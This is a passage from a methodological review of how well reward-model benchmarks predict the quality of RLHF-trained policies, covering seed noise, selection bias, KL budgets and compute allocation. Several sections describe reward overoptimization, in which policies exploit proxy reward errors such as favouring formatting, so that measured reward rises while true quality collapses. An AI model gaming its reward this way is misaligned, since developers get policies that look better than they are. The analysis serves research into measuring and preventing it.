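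Seed noise can't explain the larger differences in the study. Policies trained with the five good but poorly matched reward models scored an average of 3.6 points lower than those trained with the nine, and this gap is several times any plausible standard deviation of the noise. Repeating the runs would probably not remove the gap, but it could easily change the order within each group.

### Learning rates, batch sizes and implementation details

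Researchers set hyperparameters twice in a validation study, once when they train the reward models and again when they train the policies. These hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes a model, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update.

The first kind can change a benchmark score with little effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model and the same Tulu preference data, with three learning rates and one to three passes through the data. Benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. They then trained policies with PPO using six good reward models of this type. The reward models' benchmark scores covered about ten points, but the policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy in the whole experiment came from a reward model trained at the highest learning rate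 that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark.

Published settings for policy training vary widely. Malik and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Ma and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used 10⁻⁶, but with batches of 256 and 8 prompts respectively. Noise falls with the square root of the number of prompts, as it does with the number of votes, so each update from 8 prompts is almost six times as noisy as one from 256. Some of that noise averages out over a run, but a seed SD measured with large batches may still be too low for training with small ones.

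Details of the code matter as well. Henderson and colleagues found that different implementations of the same algorithm could give very different results. In RLHF, one important detail is how the software rescales rewards. The standard form of GRPO, as Ma and colleagues give it, converts each reward in a group into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages that response:

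advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge gives four responses rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A judge that gives 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 produces the same four advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between reward models, which makes the comparison fairer, but it also lets tiny differences, which may be only error, affect the policy as much as large ones. Without that division, the second judge would have only a twentieth of the first's influence. The same two reward models could therefore rank differently depending on whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

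The choice and order of training methods can also have large effects. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey answers in which one social group's opinions were more common than another's. They compared five sequences of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. How far a model exaggerated the majority opinion depended more on the sequence than on the model, and using DPO before GRPO gave a different result from the reverse order. The results of a validation study that uses one method and one starting policy may therefore not carry over to another sequence.

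### One shared setting or separate tuning

Most studies have the budget for only one group of settings, which they use for all their reward models. Xie and colleagues kept the learning rate, batch size, number of responses and every other setting the same and compared all the policies after 800 steps. This prevents any reward model from benefiting from extra attempts, but it can still favour one if the shared settings happen to suit it.

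Suppose a policy trained against reward model A scores 58 at a low learning rate and 50 at a high one, while a policy trained against reward model B scores 55 and 54. A study would rank A first if it used only the low rate and B first if it used only the high rate. Extra seeds at the same rate would only make each ranking more certain. In the terms used above, part of V(model) depends on the combination of reward model and setting, and a study with one setting can't separate that part from the rest.

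Tuning the settings separately for each reward model avoids this problem and shows which reward model works best once the training procedure has been adjusted to it. Shared settings show which one works best in a particular procedure, which is what a developer with a fixed procedure needs to know. The KL coefficient and the stopping point are the two settings most likely to need adjustment.

Tuning hyperparameters separately multiplies the number of training runs and requires a rule for turning several runs into one score. The obvious rule, taking the highest score, introduces a bias.

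### Reporting the best of several runs

If k runs have the same true quality and independent, normally distributed noise, the best of them will on average score above that quality by a predictable amount. The table gives this excess in units of the noise SD, along with the noise in the best score and in the average of the k runs.

| Number of runs | Average upward bias of the best | Remaining noise SD of the best | Remaining noise SD of the average |
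|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Taking the best run reduces noise somewhat, but averaging the runs reduces it more and adds no bias. Averaging makes sense only for runs with the same settings. If the runs use different learning rates, averaging would lower a reward model's score because of settings that no developer would choose.

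Comparing reward models by their best runs favors those that get more runs. With a seed SD of 0.8 points, the best of ten runs would beat the best of three by 0.55 points on average, even if the reward models were equally good. That gap is larger than the standard deviation across the nine good same-lineage policies in *RewardBench 2*.

Reporting only the best run favours reward models that give noisier training, even when every reward model gets the same number of runs. With three runs each, picking the best adds an average of 1.7 points for a reward model with a seed SD of 2 points, but only 0.4 for one with a seed SD of 0.5. A developer with the budget for a single run would want to avoid the noisier reward model.

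Malik and colleagues picked the best intermediate checkpoint, so they selected across both settings and points within a run. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, which reduces the bias from picking the best. If the noise in each pair of scores has correlation c, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − c). Five checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 would give a bias of 0.52 noise SDs, compared with 1.16 if the noise were uncorrelated.

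The size of the bias in their results is hard to estimate because the results table lists how the researchers trained each reward model but not which PPO settings produced each policy score. If the reported scores include the extra runs at a second KL coefficient, the poorly matched models had more chances to score well and still scored lower, which would strengthen that finding. The gaps among the nine good models are tiny, so a few extra runs for some of them could determine their order.

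Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *ParetoRSI-Gym* how much the selection rule can matter. They had AI agents choose training data for a language model over five rounds, with supervised fine-tuning after each round, and reported results under three rules. The first takes the model from the final round. The second takes the round with the best average on a separate set of tests, which the agents could see during the work. The third takes the best round for each subject, judged on the reported tests themselves. The table gives averages over the five subjects for two agents that worked on the same 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 45.2 before training. Each figure is a mean over three seeds.

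| Rule for choosing the model | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Final round | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Best round on separate tests | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| Best round for each subject on the reported tests | 48.0 | 48.4 |

Codex leads under the first and third rules, and Claude Code leads under the second. Claude Code appears to have made the model slightly worse under the first rule, but under the third it gains almost three points. Wang and colleagues note that the third rule doesn't describe a model anyone could use, because it combines scores from different rounds.

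Using separate tests to choose a policy, as the second rule does, prevents lucky evaluation errors from inflating the reported score, but it doesn't remove the luck of training. If a researcher trains three policies against one reward model and picks the best on separate tests, that policy may really be better than the other two, but its score still overstates what another developer should expect from a single run with the same reward model.

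## How the KL budget and training length reorder reward models

The KL coefficient, the number of training steps and the reward model all affect how far a policy moves from its starting point. The reward model that produces the best policy after a small shift may produce a poor one after a large shift. Two studies that let policies move different distances could therefore rank the same reward models differently, even with no noise.

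### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy's true quality changes as it moves away from its starting point. Human votes would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies with PPO or best-of-n and tracked the gold reward.

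Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of 0. The values of a and b differ between reward models. A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means that overoptimization sets in sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that random errors in the proxy's scores lower a, because the policy moves partly to fit that noise. They suggest that b comes mostly from the proxy's mistakes on text unlike its training data, because the policy writes more such text the further it moves. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

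Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-n after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. In best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the range from about 6 nats to 10. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because they fitted it to low KL values and extrapolated to higher ones without making the prediction in advance. That formula also breaks down near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. A version with ln(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated worse.

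*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that DPO policies can overoptimize too. It applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't show which of the two is right for DPO.

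More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful KL budget depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can improve on the starting policy by more than:

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. While the KL divergence is the smaller of the two terms, the limit grows in proportion to d, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once the other term is smaller, increasing the KL divergence can't raise the limit, and overoptimization becomes a risk.

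Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to test proxies trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(ln M), with an R² (the share of variance a curve explains) of 0.992. A curve in ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, but a straight line in M reached only 0.571. The growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. They trained no policies, so the result covers only best-of-n and an idealized policy computed by reweighting sampled responses.

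In this theory, ten times as much preference data adds only about 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget. But reward models in a validation study often differ in their training data. Malik and colleagues used two datasets, Tulu with 270,000 pairs and Skywork with 80,000, which would make the useful budgets differ by about 1.2 nats. PPO would probably widen this gap, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

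### Two reward models that change places

The ranking of two reward models can reverse under the reinforcement learning formula. For example, a hypothetical reward model A with a = 1.0 and b = 0.3 gives faster early gains than a reward model B with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, but A is easier to overoptimize.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
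| 16 | 4 | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.09 | 3.40 |
| 400 | 20 | 2.03 | 4.02 |

The curves cross where 1.0 − 0.3 · ln d = 0.8 − 0.2 · ln d, which gives ln d = 2, d = 7.39 and a KL divergence of 54.6 nats. Each curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, so A reaches its peak of 3.09 at 106 nats and B reaches its peak of 4.02 at 403 nats. If a benchmark ranks B above A, a study that stops at 100 nats would support that ranking, but one that stops at 16 nats would contradict it.

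The example depends on the two reward models having different values of a. In their PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues could fit reward models of every size with the same a. Two curves with the same a cross only at a KL divergence of 1 nat, close to the starting point, where the formula is unreliable. Reward models that differ only in size should therefore keep their order as training continues. But the reward models in a validation study usually also differ in base model, data and training recipe, and there is little reason to expect them all to share the same a. When Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data, neither coefficient followed as clear a pattern as when they varied size.

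### Why an equal β is not an equal KL budget

Giving every reward model the same KL coefficient, β, is the simplest way to treat them alike, but it can let some policies move much further from the reference policy than others. For the policy that exactly solves the training objective, doubling a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the scores for the starting policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The ideal policy then has the same spread of scores but a higher average:

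increase in average score = s² / β

KL = s² / (2β²)

At β = 0.05, a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.283 puts the ideal policy 16 nats from the starting policy. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.566 raises this to 64 nats. In the invented example, A's policy would reach 3.01 and B's 2.09 if A's scores had the wider spread, but A's would reach 2.34 and B's 3.07 if B's did. The ranking at this β would depend entirely on which reward model's scores have the wider spread.

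Noisy training data is one cause of a narrow spread. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on pairs with a clear winner learns a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, if 10% of the labels are wrong, but only 0.85 if 30% are wrong. At the same β, the ideal policy for the noisier reward model would have about a seventh of the KL divergence. Wen and colleagues flipped a different share of the labels for each of their reward models. Their main experiment used no KL penalty, which avoids this particular problem, but when they repeated the analysis with a penalty, the noisier reward models may also have moved their policies less.

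Reward scale probably matters much less without a KL penalty. Adam, the standard optimizer, adjusts its updates to the typical size of recent gradients. Gao and colleagues therefore expected rescaling the rewards to have little effect on their PPO runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty.

In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the gap between well-matched and poorly matched reward models remained when they lowered the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the poorly matched ones. If the scores were normally distributed, the lower β would multiply the ideal policy's KL divergence by about 2.4. This makes it less likely that the poorly matched reward models did badly only because the penalty held their policies back. But the policies may already have moved too far at 0.05, and the published results table doesn't include the KL divergence that each policy reached.

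The ideal policy can also be much further from the starting policy than any real run would reach. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.05, it is 200 nats away. Training would probably end well before reaching it, and the number of steps would matter more than β.

### Four stopping rules

A study can compare policies after the same number of steps, at the same β, at the same KL divergence, or at each policy's best checkpoint. These choices can produce different rankings of the reward models even without measurement error.

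Suppose A's scores have twice the spread of B's, as in the first case above, and the policy trained against A moves twice as fast. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows at a roughly steady rate. In this example, d rises by 1 every 100 steps with A and every 200 steps with B.

| Stopping rule | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B | Question answered |
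|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 3.09 | 2.39 | Which reward model gives the best policy after a fixed amount of training? |
| β = 0.05, trained until the policy stops changing | 3.01 | 2.09 | Which works best in an existing recipe, with nothing adjusted? |
| KL of 100 nats | 3.09 | 3.40 | Which gives more improvement for the same movement away from the start? |
| Best checkpoint, with no limit on steps | 3.09 | 4.02 | Which can produce the best policy if the developer knows when to stop? |

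A wins under two rules and B under the other two. All four results are valid, because a developer with a fixed training budget would do better with A, while one who can train for longer and check quality along the way would do better with B.

Stopping every policy after the same number of steps is the easiest rule to apply, but the resulting scores reflect training speed as well as final quality. Wen and colleagues first defined their measure of policy quality at a fixed KL divergence, but they found KL hard to control, so they trained every policy with the same hyperparameters instead. Their correlation of 0.610 for PPO therefore applies to one fixed training procedure and might differ at equal KL.

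Using the same β for every reward model suits a developer who plans to swap one reward model for another without changing anything else. For a general comparison, researchers can first rescale the reward models' scores to have the same spread on the starting policy's responses. A DPO study that uses reward models only to label responses doesn't need this step.

To compare policies at equal KL, researchers can save checkpoints throughout each run, measure the KL divergence of each one, and compare those closest to a chosen value. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early: it limited how far the policy moved, but policies at the same KL had the same gold reward with or without it. They caution that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds elsewhere, checkpoints from a single run could replace separate runs at several values of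 the penalty coefficient β.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a policy has been optimized. A policy can change its wording in ways that don't affect any reward model's scores, which raises the KL divergence without changing quality. KL divergence is especially unreliable for comparing training methods. Malik and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, with 16 responses per prompt, corresponds to only 1.8 nats, but a PPO policy at 1.8 nats would not necessarily have improved by the same amount.

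The best checkpoint depends on how long the run is. In the example, B needs about 4,000 steps to peak, so if both runs ended at 1,000 steps, A would win under this rule too. The rule also requires measuring true quality during training, and picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Slow training like B's in the example also happens with real reward models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy very slowly. This happens when its reward variance is low, meaning that it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy writes to the same prompt. Training then does little to favour one response over another.

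They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

(reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly, so the policy can't soon reach a region where it would learn faster. The limit applies to both the gold reward and the reward used in training.

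In the proof's most extreme case, a policy trains arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model, but trains fast with one that gets almost every comparison wrong, because that model scores one good response much higher than the rest. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters. This may be partly why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

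To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five proxies on its preferences. The proxies differed in what share of their training pairs came from the starting policy's own responses rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but compressed the gaps between its scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model for six epochs (passes through the prompts), with three runs each. They used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs no critic.

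| Share of training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Rank by gain in gold reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

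The ranks in the last column are inferred from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report, which only this order reproduces. The perfectly accurate reward model came second to last.

After one epoch, the Pearson correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.40 for accuracy averaged over the two kinds of response. With six reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the compressed reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve policies slowly. Among the other five, average accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.70 with the gain, compared with 0.60 for reward variance.

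The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can fail to predict training speed, but not how often this happens among ordinary reward models. It is also a reason for caution about which responses a benchmark uses. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses alone has a rank correlation of −0.30 among the same five reward models, although five points are far too few to establish a negative relationship.

The order also changed with training length. For the first couple of epochs, training on at least one proxy increased the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Comparing policies at equal KL should therefore favour accurate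 reward models more than comparing them after equal numbers of training steps.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that clearly separates one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's. Putting all rewards on the same overall scale doesn't remove this difference. Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model produced the highest gold reward depended on the starting policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it increased the reward it assigned the most, but it didn't produce the highest gold reward because it was inaccurate. A validation study with one starting policy can't detect such changes in the ranking.

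### When a wrong score helps

Several of the same researchers took this further in April 2026. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that some mistakes by a reward model speed up training. In the simplest version of their theory, the policy stores a number for each response, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Training changes that number at a rate of:

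probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A common response with a fairly good reward can gain probability faster than a rare response with the best reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a fairly good one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the logit of the fairly good response rises at a rate of 0.1 × 1.62, which is 89 times the best response's rate of 0.001 × 1.82. The policy soon produces the fairly good response nearly every time, and learning almost stops because nearly all the samples are the same.

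If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response gains probability, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the training time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, but they saw a similar effect in a language model. When they gave partial credit for satisfying one of two instructions, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when the reward required both.

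They used the theory to adjust benchmark accuracy. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the reward model's average score for the starting policy's own responses, because training would push the policy away from such rejected responses. Calculating this average requires samples from the policy, so a reward model's benchmark score depends on the starting policy.

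To find out which version predicts training results better, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with between 1 and 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of scores on *RewardBench 2*. They ran each combination three times, for 156 runs in total. They measured policy quality as the average gain in gold reward over the three runs, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward.

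The adjusted accuracy usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Averaging three runs makes seed noise a less likely explanation, but the number of reward models is still small. For a correlation of 0.4 with 13 reward models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.78, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The four policies are not four independent tests, since all of them trained against the same reward models.

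Shang and colleagues found similar trends with other prompts, another gold reward and a GPT model as judge. These checks make it less likely that the adjusted score's advantage depends on one dataset or one quality measure, but an improvement that small would be very hard to confirm with 13 reward models.

### Equal benchmark scores, different training curves

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the two reward models that *R-Align* compares most closely, have accuracies within a percentage point of each other on three sets of preference data. They differed much more during training than on any benchmark.

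| Preference data | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Human preferences from Frick and colleagues | 65.2% | 65.1% |

*R-Align* used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same setup, and tested the policies periodically on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, which the reward alone would not have shown.

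The paper attributes the collapse to RRM-32B's faulty explanations. A reward model that often picks the better response for a superficial reason, such as formatting, can do well on a benchmark where good formatting and good content tend to go together. During training, the policy can earn a higher reward by improving the formatting alone. In Gao and colleagues' formula, RRM-32B would have a larger b.

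A study with short runs would miss this pattern. Both policies started from the same model, so the gap between them must have been small at first, and a researcher who stopped early enough would have found the two reward models about equally good. The correlations in *R-Align* depend heavily on this one policy, so they would also vary with when the researchers measured it.

One pair of runs can't establish the cause, though. An unlucky seed might have contributed to the collapse, and repeating both runs with new seeds would test this. The policy trained with RRM-32B might also simply have moved further from its starting point in the same number of steps. Comparing the two policies at equal KL would test that, since RRM-32B's policy should still be worse if the reward model itself is the cause.

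## How to spend a fixed budget

Repeating the two *R-Align* runs with new seeds would use compute that could instead test two more reward models. Testing more reward models is better if the aim is to learn whether benchmark scores predict policy quality in general, while repeating the runs is better if the aim is only to learn which of two particular reward models trains the better policy.

### Detecting a correlation

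Suppose a study has a budget B, each reward model costs C to obtain, and each training run costs T, including its evaluation. With k runs per reward model, the budget covers M = B / (C + kT) reward models. Averaging k runs divides the seed variance (including evaluation error) by k, so the reliability of the averages is V(model) / (V(model) + V(seed)/k).

The evidence for a correlation grows roughly with M × r², and r² is proportional to reliability. The best k is therefore the one that minimises:

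(V(model) + V(seed)/k) × (C + kT)

Only two terms of this product depend on k. One, k·T·V(model), rises with k, and the other, C·V(seed)/k, falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

k = √( (C / T) × (V(seed) / V(model)) )

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) gives the same formula for medical studies, with patients in place of reward models and repeated measurements in place of runs. In one example, a patient costs 60 units and a measurement 10, and the formula recommends 3.7 measurements per patient. The whole study costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three and 8,400 with four, so using three instead of four adds only about 3% to the cost.

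If obtaining reward models takes no compute, the formula gives zero runs per reward model, which rounds up to one, so the best design is a single run against each of as many reward models as possible. Having to train the reward models changes this little. Malik and colleagues report 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, for a PPO run. C/T is then 1/12, and a second seed is worthwhile only if the seed variance is more than 24 times the between-model variance.

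A study should train several policies against each reward model when training a reward model takes far more compute than training a policy. POLAR's initial training, for example, used as much compute as 104 PPO runs. A study that had to build each reward model that way should train about ten policies against each one if single-run reliability is 0.5, and about three if it is 0.9.

Brain-imaging researchers face a similar choice between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, found that 30-minute scans were on average the most cost-effective, 22% cheaper than 10-minute ones, because recruiting each participant adds its own cost. Adding people still improved predictions more than lengthening scans. Starting from 200 people scanned for 14 minutes, recruiting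 3.5 times as many raised prediction accuracy from 0.33 to 0.45, while scanning 4.1 times as long raised it only to 0.40. Downloadable reward models cost almost nothing to obtain, so the case for repeats is weaker.

The formula assumes that all reward models cost the same and give equally noisy training results, that they are independent, and that adding more of them leaves the true correlation unchanged. The last two assumptions fail easily. A reward model from a family already in the sample adds little information, and one that is poorly matched to the policy can change the true correlation. Using as many reward models as possible should therefore mean using as many families as possible and analysing the mismatched models separately.

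Sometimes a study runs out of compatible reward models before it runs out of compute. The table compares the statistical power of two ways to allocate the same number of runs, assuming the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability of a single run is 0.5.

| Total runs | New reward models, one run each | Nine reward models, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 35% | 35% |
| 18 | 70% | 48% |
| 27 | 88% | 55% |
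| 45 | 99% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 77% |

Repeated training runs help, but no number of them gives a study of nine reward models 80% power. A group in this position could do better by adding reward models, either by writing software to handle other tokenizers or by training new ones on different base models and data. It could also limit its claim to the nine it has. Repeated runs can measure very precisely how a benchmark relates to policy quality among those nine, which is enough for a developer who will only choose from them.

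### Why some reward models still need repeats

Without repeated training runs, researchers can't tell whether a weak correlation comes from a poor benchmark or from noisy training, so some repeats are worth running even when the formula gives zero as the best number.

Each extra run against a reward model already in the study adds one degree of freedom to the estimate of the seed SD. A second run against each of ten reward models gives a 95% interval for the seed SD of 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate. These ten runs take 7,680 GPU-hours at Malik and colleagues' rate. Ten extra runs against a single reward model would give an equally narrow interval, but only for that reward model, and noise may differ between reward models. Researchers should choose which reward models to repeat before seeing any results. If they rerun only the reward models with disappointing scores, those scores will tend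 to rise by luck alone.

Borrowing a seed SD from another paper is risky. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained speech models with six seeds and calculated that detecting a given difference in how well the models serve different ethnic groups would take five seeds with 460 hours of training audio and one with 960 hours. The paper warns that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude because they rest on six runs.

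The repeats are also most useful early. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that seed variation in their Greek models exceeded the effect of every data or recipe change they tried. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They advise measuring seed variation before running the comparisons.

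### Choosing between two reward models

A developer who has narrowed the choice to two reward models gains nothing from testing a third. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of seed SD × √(2/n). For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.80 times as large as that, so:

runs per reward model = 15.7 × (seed SD / difference)²

With a seed SD of 0.5 points and a true difference of 0.3 points, this gives 44 runs for each reward model, or 88 in total.

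| Seed SD | True difference | Runs per reward model | Total GPU-hours at 768 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 6,144 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 24,576 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 44 | 67,584 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 112 | 172,032 |

The 88 runs would use more compute than the 55,000 GPU-hours that Malik and colleagues report for their whole project. They would take about 34,000 GPU-hours at the rate of the less compute-intensive mathematics runs described earlier and about 135,000 at Dou and colleagues' rate. Differences of 0.3 points are common among the nine good same-lineage models in *RewardBench 2*, but with a seed SD of 0.5, two single runs must differ by about 1.4 points for the difference to be significant.

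When the formula gives a small number of runs, that number is too low, because the researcher also has to estimate the seed SD from the same runs. In the first row of the table, a t-test needs six runs per reward model, while the formula gives four. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works through this calculation for reinforcement learning, for both t-tests and bootstrap intervals. It also shows that error rates can differ from their nominal values when the data violate a test's assumptions, as they would if one run collapsed among several good ones.

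Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models with one or a few GPUs, uses the same formula and warns against putting the wrong standard deviation (SD) into it. The formula needs the SD between runs, not the variation between checkpoints in one run or the sampling error of the test set. Verma also points out that reducing the noise can be cheaper than adding seeds. In one of the book's experiments, the model with weights compressed to 4 bits had a third of the seed SD of the uncompressed model, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. A validation study could look for similar savings, but a less noisy setup is useful only if it ranks reward models as the developer's real setup would.

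A developer who only has to choose between two reward models doesn't need a significant result. With a seed SD of 0.5 and a true difference of 0.3 points, picking the reward model whose policies score higher on average is right 66% of the time after one run each and 83% after five. A wrong choice lowers the expected policy score by 0.3 points. Ten runs in total may be enough for that decision, while a published claim that one reward model is better needs 88.

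The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation across seeds, which nobody knows in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of perhaps ten seeds, then calculating the number of runs based on the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. Medical researchers similarly sometimes recalculate a trial's sample size partway through, although *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) notes that it is unclear when the interim estimate becomes stable enough to use.

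Adding seeds until the result becomes significant produces false positives. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, avoided this by registering its seed counts beforehand. It planned three seeds for baselines, five for its main comparisons, and eight for one important pair, with the option to extend that pair to eleven for more precision.

### Several KL levels from one run

Testing 17 reward models at three KL levels would take 51 separate runs, or about 40,700 GPU-hours if each evaluation takes 4% as many GPU-hours as a run. Training one policy per reward model in a single long run and evaluating its checkpoints at, say, 4, 16 and 64 nats would take 17 runs and 51 evaluations, or about 14,600 GPU-hours.

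Gao and colleagues' results on the KL penalty support this shortcut, but the learning-rate schedule can interfere with it. Malik and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily over each run, so a mid-run checkpoint lacks the small final updates that a complete shorter run would include. A constant learning rate avoids this problem.

Checkpoints from one run also share some of their random error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three of them reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.15 independent runs. Correlations calculated at three KL levels are not independent confirmations either, since they involve the same reward models and the same runs. However, shared error partly cancels when a researcher measures how much a policy changes between 16 and 64 nats, so comparing two checkpoints from one run can show overoptimization more clearly than comparing checkpoints from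 separate runs.

### Cheaper substitutes

**Smaller policies.** Dou and colleagues trained four policies against the same seven reward models, which lets us compare the rankings each policy produces. The ranking was identical for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter policies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and the smaller one took a third of the compute. With the other two policies, the top four reward models were the same but the bottom three came in a different order. These results are encouraging, but the two POLAR models beat all the others by at least 1.4 points on every policy, so they might have come out on top with any reasonable policy. Among the smaller policies that Razin and colleagues trained, the best reward model varied from one policy to another. Using a smaller policy is therefore safest within one model family and when the differences between reward models are large.

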